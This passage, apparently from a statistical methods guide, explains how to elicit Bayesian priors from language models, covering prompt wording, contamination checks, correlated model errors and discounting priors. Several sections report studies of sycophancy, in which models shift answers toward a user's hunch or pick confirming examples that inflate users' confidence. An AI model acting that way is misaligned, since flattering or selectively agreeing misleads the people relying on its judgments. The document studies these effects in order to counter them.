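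They tested four frontier models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and varied who endorsed it. The models followed the user more often than an unnamed friend, as in the BASIL experiment, but they followed a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool much more often than the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better accuracy record. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

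Attributing a hunch to someone else therefore doesn't stop it from influencing the model's answer. "A colleague expects this to work" may shift the answer a little less than "I expect this to work", but "the literature suggests this will work" could shift it more.

Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases, they said that the score depended only on correctness. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way, and a control task confirmed that the models could distinguish the two audiences. This is good evidence against the idea that a model holds back the right answer and gives the user a different one. It is weaker evidence about the origin of the habit, because a tendency to agree that developers had trained into a model by rewarding agreement could persist even when the user won't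 see the answer.

In a further comparison, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the models had got wrong, and half were wrong answers to questions they had got right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 seldom changed its answer and barely distinguished between an expert and a user with a hunch. This is a serious weakness for an analyst who wants a model to take account of new studies, although by the usual standard Opus 5 is by far the better model because it adopted fewer of the users' suggestions.

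### Remedies that also weaken updating

Shapira and colleagues tested several system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, that told the model not to be swayed by the user. The prompts reduced users' influence, but they also reduced the influence of credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models).

Shapira and colleagues found a similar link inside two small open models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The researchers had not used any examples of such corrections to choose the weights.

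*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in training. Llama 3.1 8B was trained to keep a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason. On a fact-checking dataset, the model then gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes from a reference passage 54 points less often. On questions about obscure people and works, however, the same training improved both behaviours. Training for both goals together helped, but for every model it still failed on some datasets.

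*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) reports better results from prompting. It finds that asking a model to consider the opposite assumption brings sycophancy close to zero while leaving its response to real evidence intact. This instruction differs from telling the model to disregard the user, which may explain the improvement. An analyst can avoid the problem by leaving the opinion out of the prompt, which doesn't change how the model handles evidence.

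### Examples chosen to fit the hypothesis

A model can mislead an analyst without giving a probability. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who states a hypothesis and asks for examples. This user has no bias toward confirming evidence and follows Bayes' rule. The user's only mistake is to assume that the examples are a fair sample of the world, when the chatbot has chosen them to fit the hypothesis.

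Let p(h | d₀) be the user's beliefs about the possible hypotheses h after some initial data d₀. The user picks a hypothesis h* in proportion to these beliefs and mentions it. The chatbot replies with an example d₁ drawn from p(d | h*), the examples that would occur if h* were true. The user then updates in the ordinary way:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The average result for many such users weights each possible example by how often it appears. That frequency is Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀), which equals the denominator, so the two cancel and leave p(h | d₀), the same average belief the users started with.

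Each user, however, grows more confident. Suppose one analyst thinks the laboratory's procedure works 90% of the time and another thinks it works 50% of the time, though both started by treating the two rates as equally likely. Each mentions the favoured rate and asks the model for ten typical trials. The first gets nine successes and becomes 98% sure of the 90% rate, while the second gets five and becomes 99% sure of the 50% rate, even though nobody has run the procedure. This is a particular danger for analysts who build a prior from trials that a model invents, and it could also affect those who ask for relevant studies after mentioning what they hope to find.

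Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Here the rule was simply that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". The 557 participants stated a guess and their confidence in it over three rounds, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence between rounds. The sequences were supposed to satisfy the true rule, and the groups differed in how the chatbot chose them:

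| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group, whose chatbot was instructed to be flattering, found the rule 11.8% of the time. Participants with the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guess. Both groups became slightly more confident, although more than nine in ten of these participants were wrong.

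The evidence for an effect on confidence is stronger than the evidence for an effect on discovery. The difference in discovery between people who saw sequences that fitted their guess and people who saw sequences that contradicted it could be due to chance (p = 0.143). About 16% of the random group dropped out, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sequences, but that difference is too small to explain a fivefold gap between the random and ordinary chatbots. The puzzle was abstract and participants had nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a scientist with a real hypothesis.

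The random sequences worked better than the contradicting ones, which suggests that not mentioning a hunch works better than asking the model to attack it. Warning users about sycophancy may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated rational users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and some still became confident in false beliefs. The same happened when the chatbot never stated a falsehood, because it could still choose which truths to mention.

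### Asking blind and in pairs

Hiding the questioner's hunch takes more than deleting the sentence that states it. The wording of the question or the title of an attached document can still reveal it, and so can the fact that a laboratory rarely asks about procedures it expects to fail. An analyst can measure the hunch's remaining effect on the answer by asking the question once with that opinion stated and once with the opposite opinion.

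A single neutral wording is a poor baseline for measuring how much a model leans toward the questioner's view. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as whether Luna is the better name for a cat. The models agreed 48% of the time when asked "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% when the question also named the alternative, and 71% when asked "Should I go with Luna?", though all three questions seem neutral. Turning them into statements ending in "right?" lowered agreement by 7, 1 and 17 percentage points respectively, so the same models looked resistant to pressure or nearly unaffected by it, depending on which question was the baseline.

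Adding "right?" had little effect on many newer models, but other expressions of the same preference still swayed them. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. An analyst who tested a model only with "right?" could wrongly conclude that the user's preference didn't affect its answers. These choices have no correct answer, so the percentages don't apply to scientific claims, but the problem with the baseline does.

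Hedging a hunch doesn't reliably keep the model from leaning toward it. The models Parikh tested agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", perhaps partly because "maybe" is easier to agree with. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in longer answers, which became more sycophantic as the user sounded more certain. They also found that questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements with the same content produced a good deal.

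That led them to have one model rewrite the user's statement as a question and a second model answer without seeing the original statement. This reduced sycophancy by 1.68 on the scale of their statistical analysis, compared with 0.97 when one model did both jobs and 0.62 when they only told the model not to be sycophantic. AI judges scored flattery and validation as well as agreement, so the figures don't translate directly into probabilities.

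For a scientific prior, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. The analyst writes down his or her own probability before seeing the model's, and decides in advance how to use the answers. Otherwise it is tempting to pick the wording that gave the best result.
2. Someone who doesn't know which hypothesis the analyst favours writes the neutral question and sends the prompts. A separate model can do the rewriting, but a person should check that the hunch hasn't survived in the new wording.
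3. The questioner asks in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that this procedure succeeds in more than 80% of trials?", the same question after "I expect that it will", and the same question after "I doubt that it will". Each goes into a fresh conversation, without any memory of earlier ones, and the questioner repeats it several times to average out random variation.
4. The analyst converts the answers to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and reports the spread between the favoured and opposed wordings next to the neutral answer.

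The laboratory's results might look like this:

| Wording | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Opposed | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The spread is 1.59 in log-odds. Log-odds are better than percentage points because a given push has the same size wherever it starts. A push that moves a model from 0.60 to 0.80 would move one that starts at 0.90 only to 0.96. The second change looks harmless, but both multiply the odds by 2.7.

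Some spread is legitimate. If the analyst's hunches are right 60% of the time in both directions, the odds under the favoured and opposed wordings should differ by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 0.81 in log-odds. The remaining 0.78 of the spread is excess. The midpoint between the two outer answers is 0.59 in log-odds, a probability of 0.64, which is close to the neutral answer of 0.60. A large gap between the midpoint and the neutral answer would suggest that the neutral wording leans one way or that the model reacts more strongly to one opinion than to the other, and the analyst should then treat the gap as extra uncertainty.

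Coherence checks compare wordings that carry no opinion, so they can't detect a lean toward the questioner's view. When the model gives a whole distribution, the analyst should compare its confidence as well as its centre with and without the questioner's hunch. If the model gives Beta(6, 2) to the neutral question and Beta(18, 2) after the hunch, the hunch has raised the mean from 0.75 to 0.90 and the effective sample size from 8 to 20. After six successes in ten trials, the posterior means would be 0.67 and 0.80.

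The laboratory can also use its 20 earlier procedures to measure how much the questioner's opinion shifts the model's answers. For each procedure, the questioner flips a coin to decide whether to express optimism or doubt. These opinions contain no information about the results, so if the average answers in the two groups differ by more than chance would produce, the difference shows how far the model follows the questioner's opinion.

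### When the context is real evidence

If the analyst favours a hypothesis for good reasons, such as a pilot run or years of experience with similar reagents, blinding the model to those reasons will make its answer less informed. Shapira and colleagues think evaluators should judge a model's update by the support available when it answered, not by whether the new answer turned out to be correct. By that standard, a model also makes a mistake when it ignores a well-informed user.

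The analyst can put much of this evidence in the prompt without the opinion, by describing the reagent and the pilot results but leaving out what he or she concluded from them. The later calculation must then exclude the pilot results, or they will count twice. It also helps to present the pilot results as a document. When Ma and colleagues gave models a reference note that could correct a wrong answer, Qwen3 8B corrected itself 54% of the time, but only 40% when the same note appeared as the user's own claim. The other three models' correction rates also fell, by 7 to 15 percentage points. So a model may give too little weight to the evidence a user provides while giving too much to the user's unsupported opinion.

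Experience is harder to write down. A technician may be good at spotting procedures that will fail without being able to explain how. The analyst can still use that knowledge by asking the technician for a separate probability and combining it with the model's blind answer, weighted according to the technician's record. The hunch then counts only once, and anyone who reads the analysis can see how much weight it received.

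The alternative is to tell the model everything, including the hunch and how often such hunches have been right. The model might then detect that the hunch rests on a study in its training data, whereas an analyst who multiplies the odds has to assume that the hunch and the model's judgment are independent. But the model's answer then replaces the analyst's own final judgment, and the analyst can't pool it with the hunch afterwards. This approach also requires a model that gives stated records the right weight. Shapira and colleagues showed that models give more weight to sources with better records, but not that they give the right amount, so the analyst would have to test this by attaching real hunches to questions whose answers are known.

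## Errors that come from shared training data

Papers that the analyst has read and the model was trained on can count twice, even if the analyst never mentions a hunch. If those papers are wrong, the model may repeat the mistake, and a second model trained on the same papers may repeat it too and appear to confirm it.

### Trials that count twice

Suppose the laboratory publishes its six successes in ten trials. A year later, another analyst reanalyses those trials and elicits a prior from a newer model. If the model has no other information about the procedure and uses the paper correctly, it updates a flat prior and returns Beta(7, 5). The analyst then adds the same six successes and four failures and gets Beta(13, 9).

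| | Beta(7, 5) | Beta(13, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 95% range | 0.31 to 0.83 | 0.38 to 0.78 |
| Probability that the rate is above one half | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The mean hardly moves, so nothing looks wrong, but the distribution is a quarter narrower although nobody has run another trial.

Skipping the update is risky because the model may have given the paper full weight, some weight or none, and we can't tell which from its answer. It may even have given the paper too much weight, since one study can appear in the training text as an article, a review and a news story. A model that counted three accounts of the ten trials as three experiments would answer Beta(19, 13). *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points to an older version of this problem in networks that exchange estimates. When information returns to its source as part of someone else's estimate, the source counts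 it again, and everyone becomes overconfident.

Contamination is no reason to avoid models that know the earlier literature, since a prior is supposed to summarise that literature. The risk always depends on the particular dataset being analysed. It is small for a laboratory with ten unpublished trials from last week but serious for someone pooling forty published studies.

### Tests for contamination

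As with seed questions, the safest test is whether the data first appeared after the model's training cut-off. Analysts can also compare the model's accuracy on data from just before and just after the cut-off, since a sharp drop suggests that it had been recalling answers.

When all the data are old, researchers have to look for signs that a model is recalling answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions, some of which resolved as early as 2019. Spiro marked a question as probably leaked if all three models were correct and gave probabilities above 0.95 or below 0.05. Removing these questions, 27% of the total, raised Gemini's Brier score from 0.182 to 0.248, about as bad as answering 50% every time.

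The filter makes the damage look larger than it is, because it removes only questions that the models got right, and any forecaster scores worse without its best answers. The human forecasters made their forecasts before the outcomes were known, yet their score also worsened, from 0.084 to 0.100, so some of the removed questions were probably just easy.

A recall probe tests whether a model has memorized a dataset. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) gave GPT-3.5 the column names and first few rows of four public medical datasets, stopping in the middle of a row, and asked it to continue. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn its output into the real text, then scaled the count so that 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no match. The model scored 0 on the heart disease and breast cancer data, about 0.2 on the diabetes and thyroid data, and 0.7 on an artificial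 dataset that it couldn't have seen.

It did less well on rows from the middle of the files, with scores of 0.20 to 0.43. Capstick and colleagues conclude that memorisation probably didn't affect their priors, since they asked only about the general relationship between each variable and the diagnosis. But researchers have analysed these datasets for decades, and a model could have learned the published results without remembering a single row. A prior based on those results would still count the same patients twice, once in the prior and again in the data.

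Another check for memorisation compares a model's scores with the answer options in their original online order and with the options rotated. A model that has memorised the test should do better with the original order. *Lost in the Logic* (2024) tried this on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and found no strong effect. But OpenAI had disclosed that 39% of its own evaluation questions from that test were in GPT-4's training data. Passing an order check therefore shows only that a model isn't relying on the exact layout, and it may still have seen the material.

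Testing on private data avoids having to guess whether a model has already seen the data. Capstick and colleagues used records of urinary tract infections from their own dementia study, with 371 labelled days from 78 people. The models' priors improved predictions there too, so recall can't explain all of their value. The comparison also cast doubt on Gouk and Gao's method, which builds a prior from patients that the model invents. That method twice gave surprisingly good results on the public datasets, but it did worse than an uninformative prior on the private data and the artificial dataset. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model was partly reproducing real patients. Their evidence includes only two unseen datasets, and they developed a rival method, but an analyst who asks a model for imaginary data should check whether it is copying real data.

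A model can't look up newly computed statistics, such as the subgroup averages that Renda and colleagues used, but using them doesn't necessarily prevent double counting. The model can estimate a narrow group's average weight from published averages of the same health survey. An analyst who then updates that estimate with the survey's raw records counts many of the same people twice.

### What the literature leaves out

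Even a model that has never seen the data at hand may have learned from a misleading selection of other studies. Suppose a procedure works 60% of the time. Many laboratories try it ten times each, and only those with at least eight successes publish. About one laboratory in six would publish, and the average success rate among them would be 83%. A model that did not correct for this selection would centre its prior on 83%. More such papers would make the prior narrower without bringing it closer to 60%.

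Popularity can distort a prior in a similar way. If a thousand papers study one successful reagent and its failed competitors get a paragraph each, a model will learn what reagents usually do mostly from text about the successful one.

The argument that models' priors should have these biases is much stronger than the evidence that they do. Selby and colleagues got an unusually high prior from GPT-4 for typical effects in psychology, centred on 0.5 standard deviations. This could reflect inflated published results, but 0.5 is also the textbook value for a "medium" effect. Models' training data also includes a great deal about publication bias, so some models may already correct for it.

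Spiro's study provides the most direct evidence of inherited bias, though it concerns forecasts and not published effects. All three models overestimated the chance that a question would resolve as "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. We would expect this if people write more about things that happen than about things that don't. It could equally mean that the models didn't know how often Metaculus questions resolve as "no".

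Spiro also grouped the questions into five topics and compared the models' average error on each topic with that of human forecasters. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the models' and humans' errors had a correlation of 0.87, and Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. That correlation is based on only five points, one per topic, and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.053). After the release, the correlation was −0.28, based on only 60 questions. Both sets of errors are also calculated by subtracting the same outcomes from the forecasts, which makes them look alike even if the models and humans share no bias.

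A better test would use large replication studies published after the model's training cutoff. If the model's estimates are consistently closer to the original results than to the replications, it has learned the inflation in the published results. Until someone reports such a test for the relevant field, an analyst can at least ask the model, in separate conversations, what success rate the next paper will report and what rate a thousand trials in ordinary laboratories would show. A model that gives the same answer to both questions probably isn't correcting for selective publication.

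### Choosing the same wrong answer

Asking a second model helps if it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

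Models from the same developer matched about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. On the first, accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often, even if they came from different companies. The two best models may therefore share more of their remaining errors than a weaker pair would.

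Random choice is too low a standard for judging how often models make the same mistake, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of people who miss a question choose the same wrong option and the rest split evenly between the other two, two people who miss it independently will match 54% of the time. Mistakes in the answer key could add to the agreement, since two good models would both give the right answer and both lose the point. Kim and colleagues describe a more refined measure by Goel and colleagues, which adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. Whether two models agree because of shared text or a tempting option, their agreement is weaker support for an answer than it seems.

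Shared errors also make it less reliable to have one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, less accurate models scored too high because mistakes they shared with the key were marked correct. A model asked to review another model's prior may likewise approve errors that both models share.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions written by law students and lawyers. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

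A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member only because the other members are weaker, and the weakest model here was right just 57.7% of the time. But fifteen independent models with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would have reached roughly 98% by majority vote if all the questions had been equally hard. The actual vote fell so far short of this that correlated errors must explain much of the gap, although some of that correlation arises because some questions are hard for all the models.

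Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. This doesn't follow, because with four options per question, at least one of fifteen random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. Their finding that models cluster by ability and not by developer should also be read cautiously. They counted agreement on correct answers as well as on errors, and two models that are usually right will usually agree.

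Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate shared difficulty from shared mistakes. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. The panel's vote was right 72% of the time. Nine independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

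Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, so models' errors on questions that are easy for people but hard for models would still look like shared mistakes. The annotators' errors were much less correlated than the models', but this comparison also favors the humans. The annotators' majority answer was defined as correct, so most of them could never be wrong on the same question.

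### Subtracting the same outcome

When three models made probability forecasts on Spiro's 568 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro takes this to mean that the models act as "a single oracle with noise", and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters.

The trouble lies in how Spiro defines an error: the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Imagine questions that are all settled by a fair coin. Two forecasters know that the chance is 0.5, but each adds a small random error of their own, with a standard deviation of 0.1. These errors have nothing to do with each other. On each question, though, Spiro's method subtracts the same coin toss from both forecasts. The toss has a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's noise has a variance of 0.01, so the measured correlation is

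0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96

Two forecasters with independent mistakes would correlate even more strongly than the three models did. If their noise had a standard deviation of 0.27, their correlation would be exactly 0.77. The models may well share many errors, but we can't tell from this correlation. Removing the questions that had probably leaked doesn't help, because the correlation was 0.78 without them. The comparison with people is informative only if the human studies used the same kind of question and the same definition of error.

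A fair measure has to keep the shared outcome from creating correlation between the forecasts. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) uses such a measure. The analyst converts the forecasts to log-odds and measures how they vary together, separately for the questions that resolved as "yes" and those that resolved as "no". Every question within a group has the same outcome, so the outcome can't make the forecasts move together, and the two coin forecasters would score zero.

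This measure still counts shared knowledge. Two excellent forecasters will both give high probabilities to the same likely events, so their forecasts will be correlated within each group. The measure is appropriate for finding out how much a second forecast adds to the first, but it would be misleading to call the result a correlation of mistakes.

To isolate mistakes, one could compare each forecast with a better estimate of the true chance, such as a forecast from a group of people with an excellent record. Any noise in that estimate would then enter both forecasters' errors, just as the coin toss did. If the estimate were also off by 0.1 in the coin example, the two independent forecasters' errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.5.

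Shared errors are easier to measure when the models estimate quantities, such as success rates. If a laboratory has run each of 20 earlier procedures several hundred times, it knows their success rates almost exactly, so subtracting them from a model's estimates adds hardly any noise. The laboratory can ask two models to estimate the 20 rates and then correlate their errors. If both models answer 0.80 every time, their errors will be perfectly correlated, which is the right result because the second model adds no information.

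Spiro also examined whether people's forecasts had begun to follow the models, which would make human experts a less independent check. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared, human forecasts moved in the models' direction. After Spiro adjusted for both moving toward the truth, the remaining influence was small and not statistically significant. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so the question remains open.

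### How many sources a panel is worth

Once an analyst has a fair correlation, a simple formula gives the number of independent sources that a group is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources that each give an estimate with some error. Suppose there are n of them, all equally good, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. If each error has a variance of σ², the average of the n estimates has an error variance of

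σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent sources would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0, the group is worth all n sources, and with r = 1 it is worth one. As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it:

| Number of sources | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
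| 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

If five models each gave a prior worth 20 observations, and r were 0.6, the five priors together would be worth about 29 observations, not 100. Kahn derives the same formula for probabilities expressed as log-odds, with the correlation measured separately for each outcome.

When the correlation comes from shared evidence, it can be read as the fraction of evidence the models have in common. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) analyses this case for experts. Suppose two models each base an estimate on 20 published trials, 15 of which are the same. Their errors then have a correlation of 15/20 = 0.75, and the formula makes the pair worth 1.14 sources, or about 23 trials. Someone who read the papers and counted each trial once would have 25. The models' estimates are worth slightly less because averaging them counts the shared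 trials twice.

Published estimates for panels of models are low, although most come from models that grade or label text and not from models that give priors:

| Panel | Number of models or configurations | Independent sources they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, comparing answers | 10 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 | 2.6 |

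Choosing models from different developers makes their errors only somewhat more independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Even if the correlation had been 0.34 for every pair, the 21 configurations would have been equivalent to 2.7 independent sources instead of 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39. Errors were less correlated between different models, but the average correlation was still 0.24.

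A panel with a low effective number can still outperform each of its members, as the *SynthAVE* panel did. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member on one set of sentences and clearly worse on two others. The formula assumes that all members are equally good, so it can't predict whether a panel will beat its best member when some members are much weaker than others. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* explains that in such cases we can sometimes only put limits on the number of independent experts that a group is worth.

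The number also depends on what counts as an error. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models the same kinds of sentence task that Kohli used. When they marked each answer right or wrong, the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes. When they compared the panel's mix of answers with people's, it was worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. The second comparison is fairer when people are nearly evenly split, because it doesn't count a reasonable minority answer as wrong. By either measure, most of the 32 models added almost nothing. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more models of the same kind, without limit, would raise the second figure to 4.0 at most.

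One study started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two strong but redundant members with models that ranked 15th or lower on their own. The panels' errors became more varied, and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. An analyst who uses this method should check the chosen panel on new questions, because a search through many combinations will find some that look good by luck.

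Human experts aren't independent either. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, finds modest dependence in how close their best estimates come to the truth, and reports that agreement within a panel doesn't predict how well it performs. Unanimity is a poor guide to accuracy with models too. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine equally accurate independent voters would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

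The laboratory could estimate r for its own questions from the 20 earlier procedures, but so few would give only a rough estimate. If two models' errors have a measured correlation of 0.4, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.7, so the pair could count as two independent sources or as only 1.2. An analyst who needs a value before collecting more data should choose a high one. If r turns out to be lower, the prior will have been a little too wide, which the laboratory's own trials can correct more easily than a prior that is too narrow.

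## Weighing one model's prior against data

An analyst who suspects that a model is overconfident can give its Beta(18, 2) prior partial weight. Statisticians face a similar problem when they use data from an old clinical trial to analyze a new one, because the two groups of patients may differ in ways that nobody measured. Their methods for giving a prior partial weight also work when the prior comes from a language model.

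### Power priors

The simplest method is the power prior of Ibrahim and Chen, which *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) calls a standard device for using historical data. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

power prior ∝ L(p)^a × π₀(p)

Here L(p) is the probability of the old data if the success rate is p, and π₀ is the analyst's prior before seeing those data. Setting a = 0 discards the old data, and setting a = 1 gives each old observation the same weight as a new one.

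A language model supplies no old data, but the analyst can treat its Beta(18, 2) prior as 18 successes and 2 failures and use an initial prior π₀ that adds no observations. The power prior is then Beta(18a, 2a). With a = 0.25 it is Beta(4.5, 0.5), which still has a mean of 0.90 but counts for five observations instead of 20. After six successes in ten trials, the posterior is Beta(10.5, 4.5), with a mean of 0.70, compared with 0.80 under the full Beta(18, 2) prior.

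Some analysts instead raise the prior density to the power 0.25. That turns p^17 × (1−p)^1 into p^4.25 × (1−p)^0.25, which is Beta(5.25, 1.25), and the posterior mean becomes 0.68. The difference is small, but a report should state which version it used.

A fixed power scales the model's stated confidence, which is risky because that confidence is sometimes equivalent to thousands of observations. If the model had given Beta(1800, 200), a power of one quarter would still leave the equivalent of 500 observations, and the posterior mean would be 0.89. *Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding* (2026), which compares ways of borrowing trial results from one disease for another, makes the same objection, that the bias from a fixed power grows with the amount of borrowed data and the size of the disagreement between the two sources.

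### Mixing in a flat prior

That paper recommends a robust mixture instead. The analyst combines the informative prior with a vague one:

w × Beta(18, 2) + (1 − w) × Beta(1, 1)

As *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) explains for clinical trials, w is the probability, before the new data, that the outside information is relevant to them. Bayes' rule then updates the weight along with the two curves. If m₁ is the probability that the model's prior gave to the observed result, and m₀ is the probability that the flat prior gave to it, the new weight is

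w′ = w × m₁ / (w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₀)

For k successes in n trials, a Beta(α, β) prior gives the probability

m = C(n, k) × B(α + k, β + n − k) / B(α, β)

where C(n, k) counts the possible orders of successes and failures, and B is the constant that scales a beta curve to an area of one. The flat prior gives each of the eleven possible results the same probability, 0.091. Beta(18, 2) gives six successes a probability of only 0.025. If w starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.22, and the posterior mean is 0.22 × 0.80 + 0.78 × 0.58, or about 0.63.

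The mixture differs most from the power prior when the result is far from what the model expected. These are the posterior means after different results:

| Successes in ten | Flat prior | Beta(18, 2) | Power of 0.25 | Half-and-half mixture | Weight left on the model's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

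The mixture also works when the model's answer is far too confident. If Beta(1800, 200) replaces Beta(18, 2), the weight falls to 0.11 and the posterior mean is 0.62.

The result still depends on the starting weight. An example in the documentation of *bayprior* (2026), a software package for eliciting priors and reporting them to regulators, gives the vague part a weight of 20%. With that starting weight, the weight on the model's prior in the running example would fall from 0.80 to 0.53, and the posterior mean would be 0.70, the same as with the power prior.

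The vague component of a mixture prior can be too vague. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows that when this component is extremely wide, the mixture puts full weight on the informative prior, even when that prior conflicts with the data. A component that spreads its probability over absurd values gives every realistic result a tiny probability, so the informative prior gets the weight even if it fits the data poorly. For a success rate, Beta(0.01, 0.01) causes this problem. It counts for almost no observations, but it puts nearly all its probability close to 0 and 1. If it were mixed half and half with a model's prior of Beta(18, 2), six successes in ten would raise the weight on the model's prior from 0.50 to 0.92.

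### Checking for conflict

The analyst can also use the probabilities in the mixture formula to check for prior-data conflict, which occurs when the data would be surprising if the prior were right. To do this, the analyst adds up the prior's probabilities for every result at least as extreme as the observed one. For six or fewer successes in ten, Beta(18, 2) gives 0.036, which is a conflict by the usual 5% convention. Beta(4.5, 0.5) gives 0.078, so the discounted prior passes. When a model is too complicated for a formula, the analyst can draw parameters from the prior, simulate datasets from them, and see how unusual the real dataset is compared with the simulated ones.

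Passing the check is weak evidence with so few trials. If the true rate is 0.7, the laboratory will see seven or more successes about 65% of the time, and in those cases the check won't flag a prior centred on 0.9. A very vague prior will also pass almost any check.

A check can fail because the model misjudged the procedure or because of a laboratory problem, for example a bad batch of reagent. The sensible response is to investigate both possibilities and report the posterior with and without the model's prior.

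### Setting the discount in advance

The laboratory's 20 earlier procedures can serve as seed questions for choosing the discount. Suppose the model's errors on them were typically twice the standard deviations of its priors. A prior's weight depends on the inverse square of its standard deviation, so the model's priors should be raised to a power of about 1/4. In general, priors that are c times too narrow need a power of about 1/c².

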